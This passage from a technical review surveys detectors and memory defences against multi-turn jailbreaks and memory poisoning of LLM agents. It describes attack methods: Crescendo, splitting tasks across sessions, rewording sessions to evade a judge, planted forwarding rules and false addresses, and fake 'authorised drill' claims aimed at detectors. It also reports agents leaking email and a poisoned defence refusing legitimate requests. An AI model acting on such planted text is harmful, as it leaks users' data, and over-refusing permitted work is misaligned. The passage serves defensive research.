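Comparing the full detector with versions that have parts removed gives the best evidence that relations between messages matter. All versions process single messages in the same way, but the full detector catches 16.5 percentage points more attacks than the version that averages the summaries. Looking back at words mainly reduces false alarms.

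The detector's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is less informative, because the detector had trained on material similar to the test set, while Claude had no training for this task. Most of the harmless conversations in the training and test sets come from the same four public collections, and several kinds of synthetic attack appear in both. Hu and colleagues removed conversations that overlapped too closely, but the two sets are still more alike than their term for the test, "out-of-distribution" (unlike the training data), suggests.

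The design also limits how slow an attack the detector can catch. It keeps only the latest 24 messages and the first 256 tokens of each, although some test conversations have up to 102 messages. It can catch an attack that depends on something said earlier only if the attack leaves traces in the text it keeps.

### Explicit rules about sequences

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules instead of a trained network. Fixed text-matching programs first check each turn for 15 basic facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, whether the reply gives step-by-step detail, and whether it amounts to a refusal. Ten rules then describe forbidden combinations of these facts, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. One of the two-turn rules matches when a user states a harmful aim in one turn and asks the model to continue in the next, and the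 model then gives specific help.

For each rule, the software only needs to store whether the pattern has not begun, is half complete or is complete. Facts about the history, such as a harmful aim from an earlier turn, can connect turns that are further apart. Every rule requires substantive help from the model, so a harmful request that the model refuses does not trigger an alarm. The software can hold back a reply until it has checked the rules, and each alarm lists the turns and phrases that triggered it.

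Li and colleagues ran SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three test sets. They compared it with four open guard models, which judged each turn alone and flagged a conversation if they flagged any turn. The figures below for the four single-turn rules are calculated from the number of extra detections that the paper reports for the other six rules.

| Test set | SpecGuard, all rules | Single-turn rules only | False-positive rate, all rules | Best guard model (false-positive rate) |
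|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | about 97% | 2.8% | 62.7% (3.0%) |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | about 88% | 10.7% | 48.8% (0.9%) |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | about 80% | 3.6% | 58.3% (6.5%) |

The six rules about consecutive turns caught 172 more attacks on the English set, with 14 more false alarms, and 184 more on SafeMTData, with five more false alarms. But the single-turn rules alone already did far better than the guard models, so most of SpecGuard's lead must come from how it finds facts in the text rather than from its memory of earlier turns. Some single-turn rules may still use facts about the history, though. A guard model that read the whole conversation would have been a more demanding comparison.

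Li and colleagues prove that the software applies the rules correctly once it has the facts. The proof does not cover the step of finding those facts in ordinary language, where a new phrasing would cause errors. The researchers fixed the rules before evaluating the software but did not test it against attackers who adapt to those rules.

### Whether gradient-based detection survives dialogue

Some detectors use measurements from inside the model. GradSafe, an earlier detector for single prompts, uses gradients, which describe how each of a model's weights would have to change to make a certain output more likely. It calculates the gradient for a reply that begins with "Sure" and compares it with the average gradient for known harmful prompts. In models trained to refuse, harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients.

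In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method still works when an attack is spread over a conversation. They scored only the user's messages, not the model's replies. They scored the messages one at a time, in overlapping groups of up to seven, or all together, and used the highest score as the score for the conversation.

They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 149 successful Crescendo attacks produced by software. The harmless conversations were either 183 synthetic ones or 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. These are the AUCs:

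| Attacks, harmless chats and model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, synthetic chats, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, real chats, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo, real chats, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, real chats, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The signal partly persists for one model and one set of attacks. With real chats, at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives, the detector caught 51% of the human-written attacks when it scored single messages and 32% when it scored the whole history. When the detector scored longer groups of messages, Crescendo attacks got lower scores than ordinary chats. This makes sense because in Crescendo the user's messages stay mild and the harmful content appears in the replies.

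The threshold chosen on the synthetic chats was an even bigger problem. With groups of three messages, it flagged 8.7% of those chats but 90.9% of the real ones. Realism may not explain the whole gap, because the synthetic chats were also shorter, mostly two turns, and a longer conversation gives the detector more chances to produce a high score. A few of the false alarms were arguably correct, since the real chats included some jailbreak attempts that Sheta and colleagues counted as harmless, but a product with a false alarm rate near 90% would still be unusable.

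Sheta and colleagues attribute the weaker results for longer groups of messages to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful pattern. But on Qwen2.5-7B, where no setting did much better than guessing, scoring all the messages together worked best. Dilution is therefore a reasonable explanation for the Llama results, but it does not hold for every model.

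Their successful Crescendo attacks may also be too short for slower signals to detect in time. These attacks averaged about three user messages and had seven at most. The compliance signal in *Stateful Guardrails* needs six turns of falling refusals before it can raise an alarm, and most of these attacks would have ended by then.

### False alarms over a long history

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and a provider uses the detector by Hu and colleagues. In a million conversations, it would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks and flag about 28,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one alarm in 300 would be real. In their test set, about 96% of alarms were real, because 42% of the conversations were attacks.

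Checking many sessions makes this worse. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 24 harmless sessions is:

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

To keep that figure at 5%, the error rate per session would have to be about 0.2%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A chemist, for example, might trigger the same error in many sessions. Fewer users would then get false alarms, but those who did would get them repeatedly. If the errors always fell on the same users, only 2% of histories would be affected.

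A detector that judges the whole history at once makes one decision instead of 24. CSTM-Bench makes it possible to compare the two approaches.

### CSTM-Bench

Azarafrooz's benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, each with a different type of attack, and 28 harmless ones. Each scenario is a series of sessions with an agent that has a defined job and a list of prohibited actions. In one attack, the user asks about configuration files in an early session, has the agent summarise one in a later session, and finally asks it to send the result to an outside address. On average, only about four messages in an attack scenario are part of the attack, and the rest are ordinary work.

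Half of the harmless scenarios contain only routine work. The other 14 are hard cases that superficially resemble attacks. Some have a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval, and others divide an allowed task among several agents.

Azarafrooz tested three detectors, which the paper calls readers. All of them use Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The per-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if it flags any session.
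- The full-log reader receives every incoming message from all sessions, in order, and gives one verdict.
- The fragment reader receives up to 50 fragments. Separate software chooses them, giving priority to surprising ones.

The benchmark also has a second version of the attacks, reworded so that each session looks harmless on its own. The per-session judge had flagged 113 of the 629 sessions in the attack scenarios. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, used the judge's criticism to rewrite each flagged session up to six times, stopping if the judge passed it. The rewrites had to keep details such as web addresses, file names and tool names, so that a reader of several sessions could still connect them. The judge passed 90 of the rewritten sessions, and the other 23 sessions were left in their original form.

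| Reader | Attacks flagged, original | Attacks flagged, reworded | Hard harmless cases flagged | Routine harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The judge had a perfect score on the original attacks but a false-positive rate of 43% (12 of 28). Those scenarios have about 17 sessions each, so by the same arithmetic as before, an error rate of about 3% per session would produce that many false positives.

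The judge's fall from 26 to 14 is partly due to how Azarafrooz built the test, because the rewriting continued until this same judge let a session pass or the attempts ran out. The full-log reader's fall from 23 to 13 is more informative because the rewriting never targeted that reader. The rewritten sessions still misled it, probably because it uses the same model as the judge and accepts the same cover stories, such as an authorised security test.

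The paper is inconsistent about how many attack scenarios were left with no session flagged by the judge. Its text gives 14 in two places, but its tables show that the judge still flagged 14 scenarios, leaving 12. The abstract and later analysis also give 12, so the count of 14 unflagged scenarios is almost certainly a mistake.

### Why more text did not help

The full-log reader received everything the other two did, and no scenario used more than 15% of the model's context window, so running out of space can't explain its misses. Azarafrooz again blames dilution, this time by ordinary work. When a few odd requests are scattered among many that look authorised, the model may classify the whole log as routine work with some noise.

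Six reworded scenarios support this. The judge still found at least one suspicious session in each, while the full-log reader flagged none of the scenarios, even though its log included the same sessions. The judge assesses each session separately, so harmless sessions cannot outweigh a suspicious one, but this also gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

The paper's lists of missed attacks also show where the fragment reader's advantage comes from. In this table, the reworded attacks are split by whether the judge still flagged at least one session:

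| Reader | A session still looks suspicious (14) | No session looks suspicious (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 14 | 0 |
| Full log | 8 | 5 |
| 50 fragments | 13 | 6 |

The fragment reader caught six of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, and the full-log reader caught five. These are the cases that most need a detector with memory. The fragment reader's lead comes almost entirely from attacks in which some session looked suspicious on its own. Choosing fragments seems to help the model find a suspicious session among many ordinary ones, but there is little evidence that it helps the model connect sessions that all look harmless.

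The selection can also drop messages needed to detect an attack. In one attack, the user changes identity between sessions. The full-log reader caught the reworded version of this attack, but the fragment reader missed it. Azarafrooz suggests that after the rewording, the messages about identity no longer ranked high enough to be selected.

Selection may not explain any of the fragment reader's lead. The attack scenarios have only 22 to 40 messages, so a store of 50 could have held every message if each took one place. The fragment reader also had different instructions and received its material in order of rank, with some similar items merged. A fairer test would use the same model and instructions for the full log and the selected messages, and vary only which messages the model receives.

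With 26 attacks, some of the differences could also be due to chance. On the reworded attacks, the fragment reader and the full-log reader disagreed on eight scenarios, and the fragment reader was right on seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz also treats the numbers as showing only a direction.

The results also don't show that any reader would have flagged an attack in time. The full-log reader gives its result after all the sessions have ended, and if it flags an attack, the scoring counts every part of that attack as detected. The attacks are also shorter than the threat they represent. Azarafrooz describes slow-drip attacks over more than fifty sessions, but the slow-drip scenario has 26 messages.

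Azarafrooz is the paper's only author and works at Intrinsec AI, a security company. All the models in the experiment are versions of Claude, and nobody tuned the instructions. The data are public, so other researchers can test their own detectors on them, but the code that selects the fragments is not public.

Reading many sessions at once also exposes a detector to text that the attacker wrote. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, messages that each look harmless form an instruction to the detector when the software joins them. In others, the last session claims that everything before it was an authorised drill. The detector has no way to verify this claim, so the benchmark counts it as a miss if the detector drops an alarm because of it.

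### Linking separate requests

Brown and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for a related problem in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, in which an attacker splits a dangerous task into small requests that look harmless and sends each one separately. The benchmark uses questions that leading models consistently refuse and that weaker open models cannot answer unaided. If the leading model answered directly, the attacker would not need to split the task, and if the weaker model could answer alone, success would not show that the leading model had helped. Brown and colleagues found that splitting tasks was effective, and they propose defences that keep state across requests.

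Such a defence first has to decide which requests belong together. CSTM-Bench avoids this problem because the sessions in each scenario are already grouped. A provider can group sessions by account, but an attacker may use several accounts. Grouping by payment card or network address would connect some of those accounts, but also combine strangers who share an office network. Larger groups cause more false alarms. At the 2% error rate used earlier, a harmless group of ten users with 24 sessions each would be flagged 99% of the time. Anthropic had an easier task with GTG-1002 because its thousands of requests stood out by their volume.

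Linking sessions also reduces privacy. Someone might ask about a medicine in one session and about sick pay in another, and a record that connects the two reveals more than either does alone. The disclosure signal in *Stateful Guardrails* has this problem because the software measures how much a model has revealed about a person by keeping a profile of them, with entries such as employer, location, schedule and contact details. Anyone who stole the detector's records would have the same profile that the detector was meant to prevent.

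Deleting records sooner reduces this risk but leaves the detector with less history to analyze. If a provider keeps sessions for 30 days, the detector can't connect an email from March with an invoice in May. Keeping only selected fragments has a similar drawback, because a detail that looks unimportant in March may matter later.

Storing text takes few resources compared with rereading it. Sessions in CSTM-Bench average about 2,000 tokens. A detector that reread the whole history after each of 24 sessions would process 600,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 if it read each session once. After about 500 sessions, the history would fill Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window of a million tokens. A fixed-size store limits how much text the detector reads at each check, and the software can reuse earlier calculations for the unchanged part of the stored list. But in Azarafrooz's test, only about 44%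 of the ordered list stayed the same from one check to the next, so the model would have had to process much of it again.

For attacks through an agent's memory, a defender could keep the record in a *shadow memory*, a separate store that only the detector uses. In the invoice example, the shadow memory could record in March that a stranger's email had asked for copies of invoices, and the detector could compare this with the extra recipient in May. By then, the agent's own note no longer shows who sent the request. This approach needs only one user's history, so it avoids the problem of matching accounts, but not the privacy problem. The benefit is inferred from the design and depends on how the software fills the store, since a summary of a hostile email can carry the attacker's claim into the shadow memory as well.

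Attackers can also poison a detector that has memory. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) used a single attack to make a defence learn a rule so broad that the agent then refused legitimate requests in all ten test runs.

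## Experiments on restricting what memory can store and do

Developers can also restrict what a system stores and what a stored memory can make the agent do. Some restrictions depend on a filter that recognises hostile text, while others, such as blocking outgoing email in certain sessions, do not. Both kinds can apply before the system writes a memory, while the memory is in storage, when the system retrieves it, or when the agent acts on it. Each restriction also blocks some things that legitimate users want.

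Leong compared six defences in the same paper as the tests of 29 commercial endpoints. The attack was again the fake compliance rule planted in a document store. Leong ran each of nine open-weight models 40 times without a defence and 40 times with each defence, then ran the same number of short sessions without an attack, for a total of 5,040 runs. The models saved something from the documents in every attacked run, so the success rates below measure only how often the agent later sent an email to the attacker.

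| Defence | Nine models | Seven models with stable results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Trim the user's request to its relevant parts | 88.9% | 100% |
| Classifier on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Same classifier on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small language model judging retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Added security instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
| No tool for recalling memories | 11.1% | 0% |

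Two models distort the averages over all nine. Without a defence, QwQ-32B never leaked and the other eight always did, which gives an average of 88.9%. With the added instructions, the average fell to 77.8% only because Qwen3.5-122B stopped leaking entirely. The instructions may not have caused that change, because the model's undefended result did not recur on a freshly started machine. They made no difference on the other seven models that leaked.

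Almost every combination of model and defence gave the same result in all 40 runs, so the test is closer to nine observations per defence than to 360.

### Before the system writes a memory

The two defences that process the user's request failed because the fake rule was never in the request. The two that check retrieved documents received the rule every time and still let it through. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the judge model had only 1.5 billion parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters also missed the document, in all 120 decisions.

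Leading models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the document in 50 of 50 trials, with no false alarms in 50 trials on harmless compliance documents. Checking documents at this point can therefore work if the judge is good enough, but it requires an extra call to a large model for each document. The evidence is narrow, because the trials repeated one hostile document and used only ten harmless ones. Leong did not run these judges inside an agent or test them on the second planted document, which also asked the agent to store the attacker's address.

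Planted text can be worded as a factual claim instead of a rule. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra of New Mexico State University studied GhostWriter, an attack through emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail there. They wrote 16 scenarios, each in a commanding and a polite version, and tested them on five memory agents with four models. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the planted claims, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the agent did. A detector based on GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85% of the commanding texts but only 6% of the polite ones.

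Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model assess each memory before the system saves it. It comes with three policies of increasing strictness. The middle one rejects a memory as dangerous if

type × (1 − origin) ≥ 0.6

An instruction scores 1.0 for type, a preference 0.5, contact details 0.1 and a plain fact 0. The origin score ranges from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. An instruction in an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so it gets 0.8 and fails. The false claim in the invoice example is worded as a preference, so it gets at most 0.5 and passes this test whoever sent it. A separate test of usefulness and reliability could reject it, but a note about where invoices go looks useful. With this policy and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents still stored 70–84% of the planted claims.

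Under the strictest policy, one model applies a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. This policy lowered the write rate to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate was still 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble applying the checklist.

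A developer can also tell the assistant itself not to save memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions of this on assistants that save their own memories:

- **Simple rule:** the system prompt prohibits such memories.
- **Optimised rule:** an automated search improves the wording of the prohibition.
- **Marking:** tags surround outside content, with a strict reminder not to save anything from it.
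- **Marking and simple rule:** the assistant gets both.

The researchers attacked each version with their original text and with text tuned against that version's defence. The table gives the higher of the two write rates for attempts to change how the assistant talks or what it treats as true about the user.

| Model | No defence | Simple rule | Optimised rule | Marking | Marking and simple rule |
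|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A simple rule was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro but nearly useless for four other models. The optimised rule worked best on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, while Kimi needed marking. The Kimi results also show why tests have to adapt the attack to the defence. With the optimised rule, Kimi stored only 6.2% of claims delivered by the original text, so a developer who tested only that text would have thought the problem almost solved.

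With either the simple or the optimised rule, the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save. That test didn't cover requests to remember something from a document, such as the renewal date in a contract, and the rules might block those requests.

Other rules close the write path without judging any text. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested two of them on a simulated email assistant, along with two defences that act later. Their attack plants an instruction that lies dormant until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax, and then forwards the user's message to the attacker. An automated search tuned the attack to each defence, and 100 harmless sessions separated the planting from the trigger. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores and searches pieces of past conversations:

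| Defence | Attack success | Average score on ordinary tasks | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recall of the assistant's own suggestions |
| Save nothing once the assistant has read email | 5% | 71% | Recall of anything from those sessions |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Spread over many tasks |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% | Replies to email |

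The restrictions did more harm on some tasks than the averages show. When the assistant saved nothing from sessions in which it read email, it scored zero on two of the seven kinds of task. Saving only the user's messages cut its recall of its own suggestions from 95% to 25%. Das and colleagues find that saving only the user's messages works better for someone who mainly handles email, while saving nothing from sessions with email works better for someone who mainly wants the assistant to remember facts.

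Neither rule reduced leaks to 0% here, although both should keep the planted email out of memory. An assistant with no memory also leaked in 5% of runs. The paper does not explain this, but the hostile email may still have been in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again.

### In the store

A *provenance label* records where a memory came from, such as the user, a colleague or a stranger's email. In the invoice example, the label would preserve the source information missing from the note, so a check in May could use it. A system can also use such labels to rank less trusted sources lower. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, this ranking helped mainly against split attacks.

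Summaries make labels hard to keep. Suppose a memory system combines three records about a client:

- The user wrote that the client gets its invoice on the first of the month.
- A colleague's document gives the client a 5% discount.
- A stranger's email claims that invoices should also go to a second address.

The summariser combines them into one memory, which says that the invoice goes out on the first, with a 5% discount and a copy to the second address. If the software labels this memory as the user's, the stranger's claim gains the user's authority. If it labels the memory by its least trusted source, the user's instruction counts as a stranger's. A list of all three sources would be accurate but would not show which one supplied the address.

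Labelling each statement separately would solve this only if the summariser correctly matched each statement to its source. Keeping records separate when their sources have different levels of trust is safer, but leaves more memories to store and search.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records which earlier entries each memory came from and protects that record cryptographically. The agent can still recall everything, but the software refuses a sensitive action if the memory behind it derives from an untrusted source. In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document into memory under the user's name, and a later session retrieved only the summary. The system kept the link to the untrusted document, but so did a coarser labelling scheme, so this test does not show that the full record is needed. Leong notes that the paper reports no successful attacks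 in a deterministic test of the mechanism, and that nobody yet knows whether the system would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

*Expiry* deletes a memory after a set time. A 30-day limit would have removed the March note before the May invoice, but not before an invoice sent the following week. Copied or rewritten entries would have to keep their original date, because otherwise copies like those in the MemoryDojo tests could remain after the original expires. Expiry also makes users repeat preferences that haven't changed. Applying it only to memories from outside sources would avoid much of this repetition, provided the memories' sources are labeled correctly.

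*Rollback* restores the memory to an earlier state. The defender has to know roughly when the attack began, and the user loses everything legitimate stored since then. Rollback also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an invoice. Deleting individual entries loses less but can leave part of the attack behind. In Leong's undefended runs, four of the nine models nearly always saved the planted material under more than one name. One of them stored the attacker's address separately from the rule, so deleting the rule would have left the address. The defender also has to remove the hostile document, or the agent may read it and save the rule again.

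None of the comparisons by Leong, Pulipaka, Torres, Das and their colleagues tests expiry or rollback as a defence. Torres and colleagues reset their agents to a clean copy of memory for each scenario, but only to keep the tests separate. The case for both measures is therefore based on how the attacks work rather than on a measured reduction in harm.

### At retrieval

Leong's most effective defence removed the tool that reads the contents of memories but still let the agent list their names. With this defence, the attack's success rate was 0% on eight of the nine models. However, memory is much less useful to an agent that can't read what it stored. Leong found no loss on harmless tasks, but those tasks didn't require the agent to remember anything. Under attack, Qwen2.5-72B never attempted the user's email in 40 runs, because the list of names included an instruction to call the missing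 tool.

The ninth model, QwQ-32B, leaked in all 40 runs with the defence and in none without it. Unable to recall the rule, QwQ-32B searched the document store, found the fake compliance document and followed it. The result did not recur after a restart, but other models also got the rule from the documents. In a separate validation on models hosted by Amazon, agents without the recall tool leaked in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with GPT-OSS-120B and 13 of 40 with GLM-5. Mistral Large 3 read the memory's name in the list and searched the documents for the rule. GPT-OSS-120B reread the document during an ordinary session and sent the email before the final task began.

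Leong then removed tools one at a time from agents running on two OpenAI models. Without the recall tool in the last session, GPT-5.1 leaked in 74 of 99 runs, and it had searched the documents in all 74. GPT-4.1-mini leaked in none of its 95 runs. When Leong removed the document search as well, neither model leaked in any of 905 combined runs. When Leong instead kept the recall tool but made it report that nothing was stored, neither model searched the documents or leaked in any of 295 runs. Leong collected all these runs before fixing a fault in the memory tool, so they are better evidence of the route the attack takes than of how much the defence reduces attacks.

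Testing only whether the agent could recall the rule would have made this defence look perfect. A useful test has to run from the planted text to the final action, give the agent all its usual tools, and count leaks by any route. Otherwise it may miss planted text that reaches the agent another way, as it could through the inbox in the tests by Das and colleagues. The test also needs a run without the defence, because a model like QwQ-32B may already refuse to act on the memory, and removing recall can bypass that refusal.

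A milder defence keeps the recall tool but edits what it returns. Leong's version removes instructions about where to send email and any address that is not in the user's current message. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on each of three models. The filter would also remove genuine addresses recalled from memory, so the user would have to type a client's address every time. Leong presents it as a proof of concept that an adaptive attacker could evade, and it does not filter documents.

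In addition to its write policies, AM-Sentry can screen memories at retrieval, using a language model to drop those that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source. With the strictest policy and this screen, GhostWriter's average success rate was below 12% for three of the models and 20% for Llama. The undefended figure of about 60% seems to count only claims that the agent had retrieved, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

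Torres and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced the agent's usefulness over a simulated week of office work. For A-MEM, the screen or the strictest policy lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, and had little effect on whether the agent called the right tool. With Llama, even the mildest policy reduced usefulness, because the model rejected many legitimate memories. The losses are small, but the attackers in these tests knew nothing about the defence. Given the jump from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi, this is a strong reason not to assume that the low attack success rates against AM-Sentry would last.

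The 80-character limit in *Trojan Hippo Bench* is meant to split a planted instruction so that the search does not return all of it. It was the weakest of the four defences, because a short enough instruction still fits. When the software loaded a full list of memories into every session, 85% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with or without the limit.

### When the agent acts

Security instructions are the easiest defence to add at this stage. Leong's main test instructed the agent to verify where recalled facts came from and to send email only to addresses the user had given in the current session. Another experiment more explicitly prohibited the agent from following forwarding rules from memory. GPT-5.1 obeyed this prohibition in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini in none of its 50.

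Leong also put a warning before the recalled text, marking it as unvalidated. Both models still leaked every time. The test used only one wording and two models, but it suggests that a provenance label may achieve little if the model only reads it. Software outside the model can enforce the label instead.

Das and colleagues do this with information-flow control, an established method in computer security that tracks where data has been:

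- When the assistant reads email, the software marks the session as untrusted.
- Every memory written after that in the session gets the same mark.
- A later session becomes untrusted as soon as it retrieves a marked memory.
- The software blocks all sending from an untrusted session.

In the invoice example, the software marks the note in March, and when the agent retrieves it in May, the agent can no longer send the invoice. This works even if neither the software nor the agent recognises that the claim is false. Das and colleagues prove that a marked memory can't lead to an email in this way. In their tests, no attack succeeded with either of the two models, on any kind of memory.

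The proof assumes that marks never get lost. A summary saved without its mark would escape the policy, which is why the record of origin matters. The policy also restricts only sending, so a planted memory could still bias the assistant's advice.

The restriction greatly limits legitimate users. The assistant can't read an email and then reply to it unless a person steps in, and the software would block a genuine invoice along with the attacker's copy. The marks also spread, because a session that retrieves a marked memory marks whatever it writes afterwards.

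Detecting suspicious sequences of actions would interrupt less work if it were accurate. Leong cites a companion study of 13 models in which a detector flagged runs where an agent read a memory and then sent an email. It wrongly flagged 24.7–57.6% of harmless runs, depending on the model, because legitimate work often follows the same sequence.

*User confirmation* is an alternative to blanket blocking. The software shows the user the message and all its recipients, including any strangers, and sends it only if the user approves. The software can also ask before it saves a memory. It should then name the source, because a request to copy invoices to a new address looks more suspicious when the user can see that it came from an unknown sender.

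A weaker measure is to make memory writes visible without asking for approval. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) evaluates this defence among others. Leong, Pulipaka, Torres, Das and their colleagues did not ask people to approve or refuse anything in their comparisons, so the results provide no estimate of how many attacks confirmation would stop.

Frequent confirmation requests also take time and may teach users to approve without reading. In Rehberger's demonstration on Gemini, a "yes" to a harmless-looking question was enough to save false memories, so an approval should apply only to the exact action shown on the screen. Confirmation before each write is poorly suited to stopping split attacks and gradual drift, because the user sees only one harmless-looking memory at a time.
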